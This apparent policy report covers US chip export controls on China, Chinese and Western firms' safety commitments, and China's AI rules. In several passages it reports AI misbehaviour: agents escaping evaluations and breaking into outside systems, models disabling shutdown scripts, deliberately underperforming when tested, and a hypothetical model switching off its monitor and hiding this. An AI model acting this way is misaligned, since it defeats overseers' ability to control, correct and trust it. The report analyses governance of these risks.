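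Under the US rule described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with), or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Owners cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between sites that they run as one system.

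The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

### The effect on compute

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much compute China can assemble from its own chips. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of the site for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They looked at the cooling equipment because powerful chips produce a lot of heat. The size and number of cooling units suggested that four of the buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Moving fans and water vapour were among the signs that three of the four were running.

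To estimate which chips were inside, they used figures for Huawei's sales and assumed that chips take four months to go into service. They estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with a combined capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90 percent range for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

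The delay can also be measured in years. In August 2024, the world's largest site, which belonged to Google, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached that level two years later. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have 141,000 by early 2028, about three years after the world's largest site passed that level.

One site can't represent a whole country, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres may be slightly larger. But national estimates also show a large gap. Parrack's figure is nine to one, and the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one. Epoch AI's older supercomputer data gave a ratio of five to one for 2025. The estimates use different methods, so they do not show that the gap has grown.

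It is harder to tell how much of the gap is due to denial. American companies also have more revenue and more investors, and would probably have bought more chips anyway. But Chinese companies clearly want chips that they cannot get. According to the Institute for Progress, DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Anthropic cites similar complaints from other Chinese executives. The executives may be exaggerating to get the bans lifted, but the size of the smuggling trade suggests that the shortage is real.

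### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000, and the larger figures allow for undetected smuggling. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute and about eight times what Horinger has now. In one case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion.

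Smuggling on this scale is a serious failure of enforcement, but it has not closed the gap. If 660,000 is a third of the total, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, fewer than two data centres the size of Colossus 2 would hold.

Legal sales could give China more compute than smuggling does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and better memory, so these exports would be more than four times the median estimate for smuggling. A club that relied on denial would therefore have to limit its own members' licensed exports as well as smuggling.

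Rented chips are harder to count because they never enter China, so estimates of compute inside the country miss them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia.

### The effect on model quality

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than might be expected from the compute figures. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year while the United States kept a large advantage in compute. The prediction about compute has held up well. Chinese models came close, but later estimates still put them several months behind. The most recent are from Wang and from two reports on the November restrictions, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall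 behind* (2026) and Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026).

| Date | Estimated American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About six months | Scher and colleagues |
| May 2026 | At least several months | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | A few months | Parrack |
| November 2026 | Six to nine months | Freedom Frequency |
| November 2026 | Up to nine months, as a forecast | Ahmed |
| November 2026 | Nine months, up from three to six | Parekh |

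A lead in months is harder to measure than a count of chips, because it depends on which tests people use and companies on both sides may have better unreleased models. The lead may have grown during 2026, but these estimates are too rough to confirm that. Even the highest estimate is below 12 months, the low end of Anthropic's range.

The lead is so short partly because a single model needs only part of a country's compute, so a country with far less compute than the United States can still train a very large one. If each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 useful operations a second, Horinger could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks. That run would use about 25 times as many operations as DeepSeek-R1 is thought to have taken. In practice it would take longer, because running so many chips together is difficult and engineers would need some of them for other work.

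The shortage affects the work before and after that run more than the run itself. Developers have fewer chips for the experiments that come before it and for serving customers afterwards. Parrack estimates that even if Chinese and American models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. That advantage would matter a great deal for economic output and perhaps for war, but it offers less protection against misuse, since a terrorist group may need only one capable model.

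### Copying American models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

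Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, weakens chip controls because the copier gets some of the results of experiments it didn't have to run. The copier still needs chips to train the new model, so tighter controls could limit copying too. But they could hardly stop it, and the companies that own the existing models have to detect and close the accounts used for copying.

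Much of the evidence that Chinese developers copy American models through distillation comes from American companies that lose money when their models are copied. But Anthropic also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. These accounts make it likely that copying is common. It is still unclear how many months copying saves Chinese developers, and therefore how much longer the American lead would be without it.

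### China's own chips

China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips is older than the controls, which weakens the common argument that denial pushes China to build its own chip industry, after which the controls will have no effect. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a large state fund for chipmakers years before 2022. Still, Huawei has certainly gained from the lack of competition, and Parekh cites a *New York Times* report that the company is now central to China's AI effort.

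Huawei is still far from replacing Nvidia. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because of export controls. The controls cover chipmaking machines as well as chips, so they limit Huawei's output even as they push buyers toward it.

China's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to feed data to their processors quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. That would leave Huawei producing about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times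 as much memory as China supplied, it would reach only about 11 percent.

Chinese chips also have weaker software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they could use Chinese ones at a higher cost.

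DeepSeek's experience fits this. In 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed training of the company's next model, and that most of its output still ran on Western hardware. According to American officials and media reports that Anthropic cites, DeepSeek trained its latest model as of May 2026 on banned American chips.

Running a finished model is usually easier to move to new hardware than training one, because running it divides into many separate requests, while training needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks without serious errors. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible and how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware. If Chinese developers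 can routinely train frontier models this way, denial will still limit how much AI they can run, but it will have less effect on how good their best models are.

### After the November 2026 rule

The new rule is the first serious attempt to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. Parekh describes it as part of a broader change in November, when Washington and American laboratories moved against smuggling, offshore rental and distillation at the same time. This is close to what Anthropic asked for in May, so the coming year will test Anthropic's argument better than the previous four years did.

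The effect on Chinese models depends largely on how many licences Washington grants and whether it catches companies that hide who their customers are. Existing data centres have until February to obtain licences, so any effect is unlikely to be visible before the middle of 2027.

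## Have Chinese companies kept the safety commitments they signed?

Three Chinese AI developers have signed the Seoul commitments, the voluntary safety promises that companies first made at a summit in May 2024. The first to sign, Z.ai, promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and still had none in June 2026. Most of the leading Western signatories did publish frameworks, but several have since weakened the most demanding promise. A club would therefore learn little about how China's developers behave from a signature alone.

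### What the signatories promised

According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Companies also agreed to assess each model before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

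For example, a company might decide never to release a model that could guide a novice through an attack on a power grid. Before release, its own staff and outside experts would try to get the model to give that guidance. If they succeeded, the company would add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks these requests, and the testers would try again. If they still succeeded, the company would not release the model.

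Companies also promised to publish a safety framework explaining their approach by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They may leave out details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but should still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments.

The commitments give companies a lot of discretion. Each company chooses its own thresholds, can change its approach later if it publicly explains why, and faces no penalty for breaking a promise. The commitments also apply only to frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A Chinese developer several months behind OpenAI could argue that none of its models qualifies, but then its signature would commit it to nothing.

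### Which Chinese companies signed

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, which the UK government announced on 21 May 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Zhipu as a start-up that ranked third in China's market for selling language models to businesses.

Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, signed on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported that the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI joined at the same time. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page lists no later additions.

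DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Seoul commitments. The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and the Carnegie Endowment cautions that those absent did not necessarily lack interest. DeepSeek and Alibaba accepted similar promises in China seven months after the summit, so the forum may have put them off more than the content. ByteDance has signed neither set of commitments.

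### Z.ai's missing framework

The best evidence on Z.ai comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine AI companies. Z.ai told the institute that it had not published a framework. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Outsiders therefore had no statement of which risks Z.ai would consider intolerable, or what it would do if a model posed one.

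Z.ai does report some safety work. It has a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, who mostly deal with immediate problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It says it has held an emergency drill, keeps a 24-hour duty roster, and has tested its ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. It also has a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests reveal an unacceptable risk. OpenAI told the institute it had no such policy.

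These are useful precautions, and an inspector could check most of them. But they mainly help after something has gone wrong, while a safety framework is supposed to determine whether a model should be released. This matters more for Z.ai than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers, because Z.ai publishes its weights and cannot recall them.

The company has also spoken about extreme risks, despite its missing framework. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only head of the nine companies to sign an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk. By the next edition, Z.ai said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but had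 not published it because the field was changing quickly and much remained uncertain.

The evidence on testing is limited. Z.ai reported that GLM-5, its flagship model in the 2026 index, scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether AI can find flaws in real software. It presented the score as a measure of ability and did not say what level would be dangerous. Z.ai told the institute that it had released the same version it had tested for safety, but it published no details of those tests. It also published no results on biological weapons, automated AI research or deception.

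In its survey response, Z.ai did report running one demanding kind of test, in which developers train a model to be good at a dangerous task and measure how well it performs. It had run this test for deception and autonomy, but not for biology or hacking.

The institute does not grade MiniMax or 01.ai, and Z.ai's record is not evidence about theirs.

### How Western signatories compare

Like Z.ai, the French company Mistral was among the first 16 signatories and has not published a framework, so the failure is not limited to Chinese companies. Mistral also reported no tests for dangerous capabilities when it released Mistral Large 3. By contrast, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have all published frameworks.

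The strongest Western companies also publish much more about their tests. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts check whether the model could help someone make known weapons. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 virology questions, among many other tests, and let the American and British governments' testing institutes examine it. But none of the nine companies ran a trial on its current flagship to measure how much it helps people carry out dangerous tasks, and almost none had an independent body review its safety evaluations. A club that required either would be asking American companies, as well as Chinese ones, to do something new.

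The promise not to deploy has also weakened. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if a model came close to a red line. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced some of its own binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its safety requirements according to what competitors do.

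The Seoul text makes no exception for competitors, so these changes go against the purpose of the promise. They are harder to call a breach, because companies are allowed to revise their approach if they explain why publicly. Z.ai's case is clearer, because it agreed to publish a document by a certain date and did not.

Some of the Western companies' advantage probably comes from legal requirements. The institute notes that these companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. If the companies had only their Seoul commitments to keep, they might disclose less.

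Their thresholds vary widely too. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's compliance framework uses more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in losses, and xAI's uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. If a club let each company set its own threshold, one developer could accept a risk that another had ruled out.

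### The promises Chinese companies made at home

In December 2024, Chinese developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai signed a set of AI Safety Commitments through the country's AI Industry Alliance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, published the text.

The Carnegie Endowment found distinct similarities between the Chinese commitments and the Seoul commitments. In both, companies promise to have testers look for severe threats, to be open about what their frontier models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for keeping those models secure.

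The Chinese promises are vaguer about what companies should do when a model is dangerous. In the passages the Future of Life Institute quotes, companies agree to define "realistic safety risk baselines", test their infrastructure for security holes and assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. Much of the promised testing checks whether models are reliable in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. None of the quoted passages requires a company to publish its baselines or withhold a model that exceeds them.

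A company could therefore comply by privately setting a baseline, finding that its new model exceeded it, and releasing the model anyway. The Seoul commitments rule this out, at least on paper. But the Chinese commitments cover DeepSeek and Alibaba, which the Seoul commitments do not. The industry ministry's involvement might also make the Chinese commitments easier to strengthen.

### Grades for nine companies

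For the 2026 index, seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The panel included Robert Trager, lead author on the certification scheme for countries, and Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing. The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' scores, which run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

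| Company | Signed at Seoul or later | Published a framework | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 1.02 | 0.47 |
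| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | 0.33 |

All three Chinese companies scored lower than in December, and all three received an F for risk assessment. The institute added two indicators between the editions, which may explain Alibaba's small drop. DeepSeek's score fell by more than half, which the new indicators are less likely to explain.

The index partly measures openness. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. If DeepSeek had tested a model carefully for biological risks and told only its government, it would have got no credit. A low grade therefore doesn't prove that a company is careless. But other members of a club, like the reviewers, could not rely on tests whose results they never saw.

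The grades may also overstate Z.ai's and Alibaba's own safety efforts. The institute says both companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership. The reviewers criticized leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

### Tests of Z.ai's models

Outside tests can reveal what a model's developer has not published. CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, examined GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5, with mixed results. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. They also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those on the American models used for comparison.

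However, GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. It also appeared more resistant to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, so a club would want testers whom Beijing also trusted. Still, CAISI's results are more believable because they include strengths as well as weaknesses.

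CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. The important test for models like Z.ai's is therefore what they can do with their safeguards removed. OpenAI ran a similar test on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. It trained the model for biological and hacking tasks and published the results.

Z.ai came closer to the spirit of the Seoul commitments with its next model. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls.

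The delay lasted only 11 days, however, and applied only to the weights. Meanwhile, customers could use the model through Z.ai's paid service, with subscriptions from $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline.

Those 11 days may have been enough, but outsiders have no agreed standard for judging this. Under the Seoul commitments, the release should depend on the test results. Z.ai had not published a threshold that GLM-5.3 had to stay below, and a fixed two-week delay implied that the company would release the model whatever the tests found.

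### A signature as an entry condition

If a club admitted only companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, Z.ai would qualify and Alibaba would not, though their scores in the 2026 index differ by only 0.01. Mistral would also qualify, despite having the lowest score of all. Signing shows that a company was willing to join these commitments, but it is a poor indicator of how careful the company is.

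Requiring a published framework would be a better test. Anyone could check for one without entering a laboratory, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek could each write one with little effort. But xAI has a framework and still received an F overall. The institute's reviewers found that xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, so the framework does not commit the company to much.

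The entry condition should therefore depend on what a company does with a specific model. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai could have named in advance a level of hacking ability at which it would not publish the weights. Testers acceptable to all members could then have examined the model with its safeguards removed. If the model scored below that level, Z.ai could have published the weights the next day. Otherwise, it could have kept selling access through its own servers, where it can monitor users and block dangerous requests.

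Z.ai would want something in return for joining a club that might stop it from offering free weights, which attract users. It now loses nothing by missing a deadline, so the club would have to make access to markets or chips depend on compliance.

China could also reasonably refuse to make a promise that American companies have dropped. Anthropic and OpenAI now support the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Only a club that included China could try to meet that condition. But the US government would have to hold its own companies to the same thresholds, and after the changes of the past year it could not assume they would comply either.

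## Do China's own rules cover catastrophic risk?

China's binding AI rules deal mainly with content produced by AI services offered to the public. The main regulation does not apply to models that a developer uses only internally. Official guidance now covers loss of control and AI-driven cyberattacks in some detail, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. These gaps matter for an inclusive club because the certification scheme would assess the Chinese government's oversight, regardless of what individual companies have promised.

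### Law, standards and advice

China has no general AI law. Its legislature, the National People's Congress, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, it has published no official draft. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports.

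For now, most of the work on AI rules is done by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding law since its 2023 regulation on generative AI, and has worked through TC260 instead.

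Most of TC260's output is advice. Four national standards for generative AI took effect in 2025, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026) lists only one as mandatory, the standard on labeling AI-made content.

| Instrument | Who enforces it | When it applies | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | CAC and other agencies | Public launch and operation | Political and other harmful content |
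| AI clause of the Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Nobody, since developers get no new duties | No particular stage | None in particular |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | CAC, with other agencies | Development and use of AI agents | Tampering, security flaws, "operational loss of control" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Nobody, but regulators may use it as a benchmark | Development to retirement | Loss of control, cyberattacks, content and many others |
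| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Nobody | Development and deployment | Biological and cyber misuse, loss of control |

### Getting a chatbot approved

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC. Officials can ask how the provider trained the model and can order it to suspend the service.

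TC260 set out the assessment in TC260-003, a technical document from early 2024. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The list begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. Testers draw at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) describes a draft national standard that followed in May 2024, with requirements for training data, model security and safeguards.

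If a company asks its new chatbot 1,000 questions and 80 of the answers are unacceptable, the chatbot still passes. That may be a reasonable margin for insults or factual errors, but a single answer that gave a novice a working method for making a pathogen could be catastrophic. A club would want biologists to spend days trying to extract such an answer, because a bank of stock questions can't replace that kind of testing.

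TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

China also finalised a standard in April 2025 for the data that companies use to train generative models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated an earlier draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. CSET's summary mentions content that portrays China unfavourably, which has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous.

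### Models that never reach the public

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore use a new model internally for six months to write code and run experiments for its successor, then register a weaker version for public launch. The measures would not require any official to examine the stronger model.

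Some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened before or outside public use. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. A Chinese developer whose agents escaped as OpenAI's did would be liable for the break-in under ordinary cybersecurity law, but the generative AI measures would not have required it to test or contain the agents beforehand.

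It is also unclear whether a company that only publishes a model's weights is offering a service to the public. If it isn't, the measures would apply only to whoever builds a public chatbot on the weights. China introduced new export controls on AI in autumn 2026, but Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, concluded in the October brief of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that they did not mean the end of open-weight models.

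### The amended Cybersecurity Law

An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 added AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The new clause commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* treats it mainly as a policy signal. The clause creates no new binding duties for developers and doesn't address specific risks such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

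Legal 500 also says that the clause contains no detailed duties, but notes that it gives regulators a legal basis for later rules. An assessor from the certification scheme would give China little credit for the clause until regulators issued those rules.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published a version of this framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The first version included a scenario in which future AI acquires outside resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The second, in 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment found that it also covered misuse of AI for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

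TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of this as present behaviour. It describes models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts so they could keep working, models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, and models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The preface adds that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will move beyond human control.

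The framework covers hacking that results from either misuse or loss of control. AI lets attackers launch complex operations with instructions in plain language. An agent pursuing a legitimate task may also decide by itself to carry out an attack.

The framework's safety guidelines cover developing models as well as deploying them, while the 2023 measures leave out development. It also commits China to studying shared norms for catastrophic AI risks.

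Its list of safety risks includes export controls by "individual countries", which it describes as a threat to the AI supply chain. Those controls are the main tool of an exclusive club, so their inclusion would make talks with Washington awkward.

The framework's weakness is enforcement. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it is not mandatory but is a benchmark that regulators may follow. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on 央广网, the website of China's national radio, an official at a government research institute says that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks.

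That system is still incomplete. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre says China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

If a club chose which models to examine by their training compute, it might also find no equivalent rule in China. The principles in version 3.0 of TC260's framework grade risk by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. They do not mention compute, although GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes a special tier in the framework for systems near 10^26 FLOP.

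### Standards drafted in 2026

TC260's working group on AI safety, WG9, first met on 31 March 2026. Zhou Bowen, who heads Shanghai AI Laboratory, urged it to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. An inclusive club would need something close to this mutual recognition.

TC260's six priorities for the year, published four days later, were more modest. They included safeguards, the safety of AI agents, data protection and services that imitate people, but none named biological weapons or tests for dangerous capabilities. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that by mid-May WG9 was discussing 16 proposed national standards with more than 350 representatives of companies and other organisations.

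China's work on AI agents comes closest to covering loss of control. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines under which developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. TC260 has also proposed eight agent standards. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds that the report behind these standards deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though it also suggests limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

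Other drafts mention human control but don't test models for it. TC260 released its ethics guidelines for AI applications for comment in the spring. They list the weakening of human control among five main risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026). A draft described in China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* would sort applications into five security levels based on their most serious risk. It grades uses, so a powerful model with no public application would be hard to classify.

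The industry ministry has separate safety work under way. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that state bodies began building a safety benchmark for large models in July, covering concerns such as data leaks and false answers. The ministry's research institute, CAICT, also invites companies to register for safety assessments. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a CAICT report of November 2025 gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence a medium-to-low priority. CAICT also found that most of the coding models it examined lacked safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

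### The Shanghai framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is the Chinese document closest to a Western company's safety framework, but it is not a government rule. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published it in July 2025 for developers of general-purpose models. It covers biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control.

It sets two thresholds. A "yellow line" is an early warning that a model may be gaining a dangerous ability, and a "red line" marks an unacceptable risk. For example, a model that started to help novices with difficult steps in virology might cross a yellow line, and the developer would restrict access. As under the Seoul commitments, the developer would stop deployment or development if safeguards could not keep the risk below the red line. Chinese law contains no comparable rule.

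Shanghai AI Laboratory's first round of tests, also in July 2025, found that no model had crossed a red line. Concordia AI, which has since run its own monitoring platform, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

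No regulator has made the framework compulsory. Its best route into policy is through people such as Zhou, who can argue for its methods in WG9, which is writing standards with more official weight.

### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) around the February 2025 Paris summit and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s and gradually gained influence over policy.

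CnAISDA is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. It has official support and represents Chinese expertise abroad, but it can't demand access to a company's model or order changes to it. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety in July 2025, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

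The American and British institutes cannot block a release either, but they are government offices that test models themselves. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that talks between the two governments need agencies on both sides that can evaluate models and set thresholds. In China those jobs are spread across the CAC, TC260, CAICT and the state-backed laboratories, so a club that dealt only with CnAISDA would be talking to experts who lack the authority to carry out what they agreed to.

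### Five entry conditions

The table shows how China and the United States would do in December 2026 if a club asked every member to have five things in law.

| Entry condition | China | US federal law | US state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | No | No | Yes in California; New York from 2027 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Advice only | No general duty | Partly, through published risk assessments |
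| Incident reports | Partly, for security incidents and illegal content | No general duty for AI | Yes in California; New York from 2027 |
| Outside audit | Optional | No | Illinois from 2028 |
| Power to halt a release | Yes for public services, mainly over content | No general power | Not in California |

For example, a new model doing ordinary work inside a company might switch off the software that monitors it and hide this from its developers. It would harm no outside network and produce no illegal content.

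In China, the company would not have had to publish a plan for such an event, test for it beforehand, or hire an outside assessor. China's cybersecurity rules require network operators to report security incidents, but the company could argue that this was not one. TC260 issued guidance on AI emergencies in September 2025, but Concordia AI found that it does not explicitly address frontier risks. The CAC could refuse to register a public service built on the model, but only if it found out.

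In California, a large developer would already have published its framework under SB 53. It would also have to report the deception within 15 days if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But no California official could stop the company from releasing the model.

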